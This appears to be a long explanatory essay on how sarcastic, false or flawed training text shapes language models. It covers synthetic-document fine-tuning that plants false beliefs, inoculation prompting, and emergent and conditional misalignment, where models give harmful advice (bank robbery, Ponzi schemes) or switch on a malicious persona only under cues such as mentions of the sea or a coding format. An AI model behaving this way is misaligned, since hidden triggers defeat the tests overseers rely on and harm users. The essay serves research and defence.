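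The same skill could help developers find wrong labels in a dataset. They can have a model relabel every example, then check those where the new label differs from the existing one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with the accepted labels for the English sitcom clips. GPT-4o's labels matched 67% of the accepted ones, averaged over the two categories.

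To see how well a model with that accuracy would find labelling errors, suppose there are two categories, 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model's mistakes are independent of the labelling errors.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong labels found | Correct labels disputed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67 | 297 | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 84% | 98% |

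If a person checked the labels that the weakest model disputed, more than four in five would turn out to be correct. The best models reached 98% accuracy on ContentBench, and at that level the method would save a great deal of work. The gain comes mostly from disputing fewer correct labels, so a capable model helps more than one would expect from the rise in recall alone.

Looking for label errors where the annotator and the model disagree has a weak point, which is the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. If a deadpan remark misleads both, they will agree on the wrong label and nobody will check it again. Systematic errors are therefore the hardest to find this way, as well as the most harmful to learn from. Haman cites evidence that errors in model-written labels aren't random and can pass to other models trained on those labels.

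False alarms matter even more when the target is rare. Suppose that 1% of web documents are sarcastic, and that a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of sincere documents. Out of 10,000 documents, it would remove 95 sarcastic and 495 sincere ones, so its precision would be 16%. On a test where half the documents were sarcastic, the same filter's precision would be 95%.

### The glue on the pizza

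In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which are search summaries written by a language model, presented the Reddit joke about glue as advice. Google explained that forums often provide good first-hand information but can also contain "sarcastic or troll-y content".

Fortune reported in June that the advice was still appearing after the first round of publicity. According to 9to5Google, AI Overviews had started to use news articles about the mistake as a source for the same advice. This failure differed from the first because the news articles weren't sarcastic. They mentioned the tip as an example of bad advice, and the summary repeated it without that context.

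In both cases, the model misread a page in its prompt, so removing that page from the search results would also remove the joke from the prompt. The episode can't show what would have happened if the model had trained on the joke, in which case there would be no single page to remove.

Later models would probably handle such pages better, given the scores on ContentBench and on satirical news. But the prompts in both tests gave hints. Haman's listed sarcastic critique as a possible answer, and Gupta and colleagues' said that the articles were satire. Someone who asks about sliding cheese gives no such hint, so the model also has to consider, without prompting, that a helpful-looking reply might be a joke. A direct test would put a deadpan joke among ordinary search results, ask a plain cooking question and count how often the joke appeared in the answer.

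## Whether recognising an error prevents learning it

Recognising an error, not learning it during training, and still recognising it after training are three separate abilities. Tests of sarcasm detection and fact-checking measure only recognition, because they require the model to judge a text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicted the next token, without requiring any such judgement.

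### Why surprising text teaches the most

Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. It turns these scores, z, into probabilities with

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>

If the model gave the observed token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss on that token's logit has size 1 − p, and training raises the logit in proportion. The gradient has size 0.98 for a token with a probability of 0.02, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. A model that has learned that glue doesn't belong in pizza sauce gives "glue" a low probability, so training on the joke raises that token's logit by close to the largest possible amount.

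Recognising an error can reduce the push towards it, but only if recognition makes the model assign the error a higher probability. In a thread full of glue jokes, a model may predict another one and learn little from it. Recognising that a page is false helps less, because it doesn't identify which falsehood comes next. Suppose a model predicts with certainty that a page will give a wrong oven temperature, and assigns equal probability to ten wrong temperatures. The one on the page has a probability of 0.1, so it gets a push of 0.9.

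It also matters what the push changes. The loss on a joke page falls if the model learns that pages like this one say "glue", and it falls just as much if the model learns that glue is the answer. A model with only two adjustable numbers shows how training divides the learning between them:

log-odds of "glue" = a + b × t

Here t is 1 on pages labelled as jokes and 0 on plain pages. The model's tendency to say "glue" on any page is a, and its extra tendency on labelled pages is b. Suppose b starts at zero and the model gives "glue" a probability of 2% everywhere. If the model trains only on labelled pages that say "glue", every step raises a and b by the same amount, because they have equal weight in the score on those pages.

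| Training pages | "Glue" on labelled pages | "Glue" on plain pages |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 2% |
| Labelled jokes only | 90% | 30% |
| Labelled jokes, and plain pages with correct advice | 90% | 2% |

In the second row, the model has become 15 times as likely to recommend glue on a plain page, although every joke it trained on had a label. In the last row, the training data also includes plain pages with correct advice. These pages lower a without changing b, so the model can fit both kinds of page only by associating the joke with the label.

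A real network has far more than two numbers and needn't split the learning evenly. But the same thing happens in its last layer, where a training step on one page changes the token's logit on another page by

η(1 − p)(h · h′)

where η is the learning rate, and h and h′ are lists of numbers describing the network's internal activity on the two pages. The more activity the pages share, the more of the lesson carries over. A joke about sliding cheese and a sincere question about sliding cheese probably share a lot.

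### Twenty-four false facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of what models absorb from false text. It uses synthetic document fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on machine-written documents that all present a chosen claim as true. The claims were 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
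| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually one fact at a time.

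They then measured how deeply the model held the belief. Some tests checked whether it used the false fact in other tasks. A model trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the belief, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Finally, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to see whether it represented the false fact the same way it represents true ones.

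Except for the egregious facts, the false beliefs mostly passed the tests. The models used these beliefs in unrelated tasks and often argued that the opposing model was wrong. More thinking time didn't correct the beliefs either. Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the fact that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but the model still chose 450°F. Models switched between the true and false versions within a single chain of reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

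For comparison, the researchers put false facts in the prompt without training the model on them. The model often accepted these facts, but frequently rejected them when challenged. A model can therefore reject a false fact in its prompt more easily than one it was trained on.

Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but the documents were concentrated at the end of training, and hardly anything in them contradicted the false fact. In a web crawl, a myth is scattered among pages that correct it, so these numbers don't show how many copies would be enough to produce belief during pretraining.

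The more plausible a false fact was to the model before training, the better training worked at making the model believe it. The researchers measured this prior plausibility as the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests of belief. The model's own ratings of how plausible each fact sounded predicted less of the variation, so a model's statements about a claim can be less informative than the probability it assigns to the claim.

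The gradient argument partly explains why implausible facts are hard to learn. The push can never exceed 1, however absurd the claim, but the model has further to move when it starts out finding the claim less probable. Going from a probability of 2% to 90% requires a change of 6.1 in the log-odds, and going from 0.01% to 90% requires 11.4. Implausible claims also conflict with much else that the model has learned. A strong model's knowledge therefore gives it some protection, mainly against claims so absurd that few people would sincerely repeat them.

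More capable models were otherwise no harder to mislead. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed six of the false facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### Warnings inside the documents

Slocum and colleagues also tested directly whether recognising a falsehood prevents a model from learning it. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. In a third, the notice announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

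When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and said that the contents were false. Yet after training on the documents, the models believed all but the egregious facts about as strongly as if there had been no notice. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models may not use their ability to recognise falsehoods during training, or that they may recognise the falsehoods and absorb them anyway.

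The two-number model suggests how this can happen. Every document about the false fact had a notice, and the ordinary web pages in the mixture were generally about something else. Nothing in the data showed the model what to say about cakes when the notice was absent, so training did not push it to make the false temperature depend on the notice.

One change that did work was training the model on conversations whose instructions described the false world, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When those instructions were removed, the model no longer held the false belief, for any class of fact. Putting the same instructions at the top of a document instead of in a conversation weakened false beliefs but didn't prevent all of them.

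Lower surprise may be part of the reason, since the instructions had already described what the model was about to say. But the longer notice also summarised the false story and hardly helped, so the instruction to pretend seems to matter in itself. Slocum and colleagues think it let the model learn the false answers as part of a role, without changing how it normally answers.

### What models still recognise afterwards

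Training on an error can weaken the ability to recognise it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts, then gave them text based on those facts and asked what was wrong with it. The models usually failed to find the falsehood, unless it was among the least plausible.

By contrast, the model trained on the false law of gravity used that law when solving physics problems, even though it could recognise the error. Under the false law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of the correct quarter. When the researchers asked the model to critique a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. A developer who tested this model only by asking whether the law was true would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

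Before training, the Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as clearly artificial. After training, each model rated documents about the false fact it was trained on as more realistic. For some of the plausible facts, the models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. They then gave each model a statement and used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the ten most strongly indicated words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The table gives the average counts when the model had just finished reading the statement.

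| Model | Statement | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True fact | 0.007 |
| Original | False fact | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned | False facts used to train other copies | 0.324 |

The fine-tuned models still flagged other falsehoods, though about 40% less strongly than the original model did. They treated the false fact they had been trained on as the original model treated a true one. This result agrees with the critique test, but words for falsity are only a rough sign of disbelief, and the gravity example shows that a model can act on a claim in one setting and reject it in another.

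The damage extended beyond the chosen fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether things were real or fictional. Half were real, such as the mineral olivine, and half were invented for the test, such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". The score was the average probability a model gave to "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938, while the fine-tuned models averaged 0.620.

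Nearly all of the drop came from the model accepting invented things as real. The probability it gave to an invented thing being real rose from about 1% to 34%, while the probability for real things stayed around 95%. Famous fictional names such as Hogwarts were much less affected. Scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

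These results give developers a reason to screen text with a model that hasn't yet trained on it, because a model that has learned a myth from the same web crawl may no longer flag it.

### When source labels help

In two older experiments, information about a source changed what a model learned from a text. In one, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings to represent a reliable and an unreliable source. Each statement marked with one of these strings gave a made-up alias for a famous person. Their main model had 2.8 billion parameters.

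Judging by its training losses, the model learned to predict new statements from both sources almost equally well, but it relied more on the reliable source's statements when answering questions. So a model can learn that a source says something without fully treating it as true. On one test, however, statements with a string the model had never seen before had more influence than those with the reliable source's string, which the researchers couldn't explain.

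Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much useful knowledge small models store when most of their training text is junk. They trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of information each could reproduce. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and 100 appearances of each useful fact, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. When every useful document started with the same special token, they stored half as much as they did without junk, even though the training included no explanation of the token.

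For a model with 100 million parameters, Allen-Zhu and Li's figures imply about 100 million bits of useful knowledge without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. They suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose as the token. Repeating the useful facts also helped, but it took much more training. Models that saw each useful fact 1,000 times among junk stored about three-quarters as much as models that saw each fact only 100 times without junk. The experiment measured how much useful knowledge junk crowds out, and didn't test whether a label stops a model from learning a false claim as fact.

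Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their false documents and found little. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or nobody, and belief hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but that rewrite also made the documents more generic. The most important factors were that the documents stated the false fact directly and didn't contradict each other.

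The likely reason is again the lack of contrast between reliable and unreliable sources. In the alias experiment, relying on one source over the other helped the model predict answers elsewhere in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li's token distinguished useful text from junk within a single training run. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every document supported the same false fact, whatever names it cited, so reputable sources were no more accurate than obscure ones. A model might have learned to prefer reputable sources in pretraining, but 40,000 documents that agree could easily overwhelm an effect as small as the one in the alias experiment.

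Sutradhar and Roger ran into the same problem when they tried to train one model to treat any statement in a marked field of the prompt as true, and to behave normally when the field was empty. They trained it on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, with each document's fact in the field. When they used only these documents, the false beliefs also appeared in answers where the field was absent, at a rate of 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest. They dealt with this by adding ordinary questions paired with the original model's own answers, with the field absent, empty or irrelevant. These examples play the same role as the contrasting plain pages in the two-number model.

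The final model trained on hundreds of times as many false facts as the single-fact models, yet it kept more of its ability to tell what is real, scoring 0.842 compared with their 0.620. The field probably helped because it marked each false fact as false in advance, but the ordinary questions may also have helped.

### Putting recognition to work

Ordinary training has no step in which a model evaluates a document and discounts it, so a developer has to add one. The developer can run a model on each document before training and use its output to drop the document, correct it, give it less weight or label it.

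The 100 replies about sliding cheese, 45 of them correct and 55 repeating the glue joke, can illustrate what each of these does. The table assumes that a model recognises 40 of the jokes and mistakes no correct replies for jokes. It counts the replies that would shape the answer to a plain question.

| Treatment of the 40 recognised jokes | Correct replies | Glue jokes | Jokes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
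| None | 45 | 55 | 55% |
| Count each as a fifth of a reply | 45 | 23 | 34% |
| Drop them | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Label them as jokes, if the model keeps labelled text fully separate | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Replace them with correct advice | 85 | 15 | 15% |

Reweighting multiplies the push from each token by a weight. With a weight of 0.2, the push from a token with a probability of 0.02 falls from 0.98 to about 0.2. Reweighting suits uncertain cases because the weight can follow the recogniser's confidence, and a good document flagged by mistake still contributes to training, though less than it otherwise would.

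Replacing the jokes looks best in the table but requires the most from the recogniser, which needs a correct way to stop cheese sliding. Recognising a joke about glue doesn't supply one. Labelling the jokes takes less work and preserves the text, so the model can still learn what jokes look like. But the 25% is a best case, and the notices in Slocum and colleagues' documents fell far short of it.

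None of these treatments affects the 15 jokes that the recogniser missed. A more capable model helps most by missing fewer jokes. Dropping, replacing or reweighting the jokes it recognises then improves the data, so that even a much weaker model can learn from it.

### Requesting the bad behaviour

A developer can also use inoculation prompting, which means leaving a bad answer in the training data but changing the question so that the answer becomes appropriate. For the glue joke, the developer would add a request for a deadpan joke to the cooking question during training, then leave the request out when real users ask.

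In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and later removed it, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

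Tan and colleagues' explanation follows the gradient argument that once the instruction has made Spanish likely, Spanish words are no longer surprising and produce little pressure to change the model's general behaviour. To test this, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. A similar lesson about a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well, so they consider the mechanism only partly understood.

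Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They also measured how strongly each candidate request brought out the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well the request protected the model.

| Training data | Flaw | Request during training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
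| Restaurant reviews | Reviews mentioning ambiance always had high scores | Give those reviews higher scores | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic problems | The user's proposed answer was always right | Treat the user as correct | 0.57 |
| Reddit replies | Persuasive but abusive | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

In all four cases, the best requests reduced the bad behaviour and largely preserved the useful skill. The correlations support the idea that a request works by making the bad behaviour expected. The result for Qwen 2, a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, fits less well. None of the requests made it produce cheating code before training, yet they still protected it. It may have learned to follow the request early in training, which would have made the rest of the cheating code less surprising.

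A small change in wording can make a request much less effective, as happened in the arithmetic case when "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was changed to "Respond as if". The method also depends on whether the model complies with the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a later paper comparing inoculation prompts with another technique, found that requests for harmful behaviour such as bad medical advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the original model refused. The paper therefore tried ten rewordings of one request and kept the most effective one, which asked the model to play a villain.

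More importantly, inoculation doesn't necessarily remove what the model has learned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Including the instruction during training prevented this in ordinary use, but when the researchers gave the model the instruction again, 22% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. The rate fell to 12% when the training used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had written itself, to which it assigned higher probability.

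Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the behaviour back. In another of their experiments, the training instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and the examples matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it, and some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that, with an invented marker word, negating the instruction or replacing the marker with ordinary synonyms often still triggered the bad behaviour.

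We would expect these failures if a lesson carries over from one prompt to another in proportion to the internal activity they share. "Adopt an unexpected character" and "never adopt any unexpected characters" have opposite meanings but share most of their words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured this activity and found that prompts whose activity was closer to that of the training instruction brought back more of the suppressed behaviour. Similarity in activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

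Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. They still consider it worthwhile if developers know that a model can pass standard tests but misbehave under a familiar-looking prompt.

Adding contrasting examples makes the method more selective. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on data in which 95% of the examples combined a good habit with a bad one, such as French with capital letters or useful historical background with dangerous sports advice. They requested the bad habit in the prompts for those examples and paired the clean 5% with varied prompts that didn't request it. They repeated the clean examples until these made up a quarter of the training. On average over six such datasets, the models showed less of the bad habit and kept more of the good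 one than with plain inoculation. Repeating the clean 5% worked about as well as having 25% or 50% distinct clean examples.

In the experiment, the bad habit spread considerably when Dymkiewicz and colleagues let bad examples into the clean group. Putting clean examples in the other group made little difference to how well the method suppressed the habit. A developer with an imperfect recogniser should therefore call an example clean only when the model is very sure. This is much easier than sorting every reply on a forum, because the recogniser can leave all the doubtful ones in the group that gets the request.

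## How wrong training examples change behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on wrong answers can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

A developer who trains a model on flawed examples may see any of four results. The model may do worse on the task it trained on. It may start inventing answers to questions it used to get right. It may take on a different character (often called a persona), such as a malicious or sarcastic one. Or tests may show no change, either because the training did no harm or because the tests missed the harm.

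### Bad advice in eight subjects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report the car-advice experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They credit the discovery of emergent misalignment to Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming.

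Wang and colleagues tested whether other kinds of wrong answer have the same effect. They covered health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user queries and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, for example telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

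The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy the same 44 test questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct advice did. A version of GPT-4o with no safety training responded in much the same way, so the effect isn't simply a loss of safety training.

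Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones, which led to more satirical or absurd replies. The scoring counted such replies as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, so some of the small difference may come from excluding harmful jokes.

The harm spreads widely but unevenly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B was trained on wrong career advice. It then gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, and less often to questions about its worldview and about everyday relationships. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. That fits the gradient argument about shared activity.

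### Inferring who would give such answers

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the effect is similar to the persona selection model. Fine-tuning on wrong answers makes a language model more likely to take on characters who would give those answers, so those characters' other habits also appear in unrelated conversations.

An invented example shows why the share of wrong answers might matter. Suppose a competent author is wrong 5% of the time, a careless one 50% and a deliberately misleading one 95%. Before seeing any answers, a model assigns a 90% probability to the author being competent, 9.9% to careless and 0.1% to deliberately misleading. It then reads 20 answers and updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, assuming that one author wrote them all.

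| Wrong answers out of 20 | Competent | Careless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 5 | 58% | 42% | Under 1% |
| 10 | Under 1% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| 18 | Under 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 20 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

Honest people who make mistakes also get many things right, so an author who is nearly always wrong is probably doing it on purpose. With these numbers and a large enough sample, a misleading author is the best explanation when more than 78% of the answers are wrong. The 78% is only an illustration, because real training only approximates this reasoning and a model needn't represent the answers as coming from a single author.

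Reinforcement learning gives some evidence that the characters exist before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model was shown no examples of bad answers and received only a score for each of its own attempts, but it still became misaligned on other subjects. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT". A score contains far less information than a page of text, so the training probably selected a character the model could already play.

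### Sarcasm among the controlling features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, each corresponding to a direction in the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared the features' activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.

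A feature that becomes more active might only be a side effect of misalignment. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o by adding each of the 1,000 directions to its activity. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned, so these features help cause the behaviour.

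The strongest feature was a "toxic persona", which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones.

Six of the ten features concern sarcasm, three of them directly.

| Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
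| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
| Understatement | Stories that play down something serious |
| Scathing review | Snide negative reviews |

The sarcastic-advice feature activates strongly on passages such as a mock yoga lesson that tells readers to keep going when the pain becomes unbearable. In chat logs, the three direct features activate most strongly on requests for a sarcastic assistant.

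Steering a model towards the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering towards the sarcasm-and-satire feature could cause factual errors. Obviously wrong training answers tended to activate the sarcasm-and-satire and sarcasm-in-fiction features, and subtly wrong answers tended to activate the understatement feature. The models in which the sarcasm-in-fiction feature was most active also gave more satirical replies, although that comparison used only one training run per dataset.

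These features suggest a second way sarcastic text could do harm. The glue joke could teach a model a false fact about sauce, but thousands of such jokes also teach it to imitate someone who gives bad advice for fun. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can make that imitation more likely. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained without sarcastic text would respond differently to wrong answers, so we don't know how much sarcasm contributes.

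### Mistakes that people really made

The bad advice in those experiments was deliberately wrong and written entirely by language models. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed examples written by people. These included 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, 6,000 insecure functions from public software, and 1,876 broken or unsuitable questions and answers. Some of the broken examples resembled obtuse examples because they referred to a graph that the model couldn't see.

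Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset the researchers used. With further training, models began to give garbled answers, some of which were harmful. One model, trained on ordinary, correct Python functions, suggested urinating on the lawn to assert dominance over a neighbour.

Flawed human data was only slightly and inconsistently worse than good human data, and it barely activated the toxic persona feature. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers reduced the garbling and the harm. The cause therefore seems to be the difference between human writing and the model's own, rather than human error. The researchers don't rule out that more clearly malicious human text could cause emergent misalignment, and they didn't test a collection of sarcastic replies.

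### How many wrong answers it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the training set at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to reach 75% of the programming examples to have even a mild effect. In both subjects, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, though the misalignment score was still zero.

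In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested a larger set of mixtures. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four subjects, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers wrong. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 new questions in the same subject. The table gives the number of answers judged poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong examples.

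| Share of wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The paper contradicts itself about these results. According to its abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically lowers performance but not moral alignment. According to its conclusion, both drop dramatically, while according to its results section, the effects on both are insignificant. The figures support the results section, since poor answers were about as rare with 10% or 25% wrong data as with no fine-tuning.

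One measure, the number of "excellent" answers on finance, did fall sharply, from 89 for the original model to 16 for the model trained with 10% wrong examples. But with 25% wrong examples it was 14, so the errors probably weren't the main cause. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a plainer style of answer. Ouyang and colleagues had no model fine-tuned on fully correct examples to settle this, and their graphs use the original model in its place.

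Subtly wrong examples usually did less damage than obviously wrong ones within the subject they covered. When 75% of the law examples were wrong, subtle errors led to 10 poor or dangerous answers and obvious errors led to 41. On general moral questions, subtle errors did more damage when 90% of the data was wrong, the highest share. The rate of harmful answers was then 38.9% for subtle errors in finance and 22.5% for obvious ones, and 46.5% and 29.7% in law. When 50% or less of the data was wrong, neither kind of error in these two subjects led to any harmful answers, and wrong code led to none at any share. The figures for health are identical to those for finance, probably because of a copying mistake.

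The two papers disagree about moderate proportions of wrong data, since Wang and colleagues found misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong. Part of the reason may be that Ouyang and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful reply, this test will usually miss it, while repeated sampling will find it. Ouyang and colleagues also rated replies on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), which may not be comparable with Wang and colleagues' misalignment score.

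In both papers, task performance falls and the model's character changes mostly when the share of wrong examples is far above the error rate a careful developer would expect. Accuracy can also get clearly worse without the model developing a harmful character. With 75% insecure code, Ouyang and colleagues found 29 poor or dangerous programming answers and no harmful moral ones.

### When dilution hides the damage

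Mixing bad examples with good ones can make the bad behaviour depend on context. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o trained on them gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, and its TruthfulQA score didn't fall. The researchers then reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when users said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when they asked about making money quickly in the maritime industry.

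These answers went beyond poisoned recipes, so the model had learned a broadly harmful character that it adopted only when the prompt involved the sea. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat produced stronger results. The cue in this case was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the programming examples but is not a harmful request. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

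| Insecure code in the mixture | Model | With the coding cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | 22.3% | Under 0.4% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 25.0% | Under 0.4% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | 31.2% | Under 2.1% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | Under 2.1% |

Models trained on data containing only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment when the cue was present. Including 10% good chat in the training data was enough to make a model look safe on the standard questions.

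The model with two adjustable numbers, a general tendency and an extra one for labelled pages, helps explain this. The good examples lower the general tendency to misbehave but not the extra tendency on fish or code, because they include neither topic. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so topic did not distinguish the good examples from the bad.

The same problem affects attempts to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1% after 120 examples, although a summary table in the paper gives the number as 200. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%. But these tests contained no coding cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 good chat examples, and 0.41% of its answers were still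 misaligned when they added the cue, ten times the rate without it.

Correcting bad examples may work better than deleting them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice mixed with harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones reduced emergent misalignment more than deleting the same quarter did. Rewording the answers while keeping the bad advice had no clear benefit, so the improvement seems to come from the correct content.

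The example with 20 answers suggests why. If all 20 are wrong and a developer deletes five, the remaining 15 are still all wrong, so the misleading author keeps a probability of over 99%. If the developer corrects the five instead, 15 of 20 are wrong, and the careless author becomes the best explanation. A correction also shows the model what to say in the same context where it had learned to misbehave.

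### Confident invention after unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful even when every example is correct. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on facts it didn't know. It learned them slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. Researchers call such confident false answers hallucinations.

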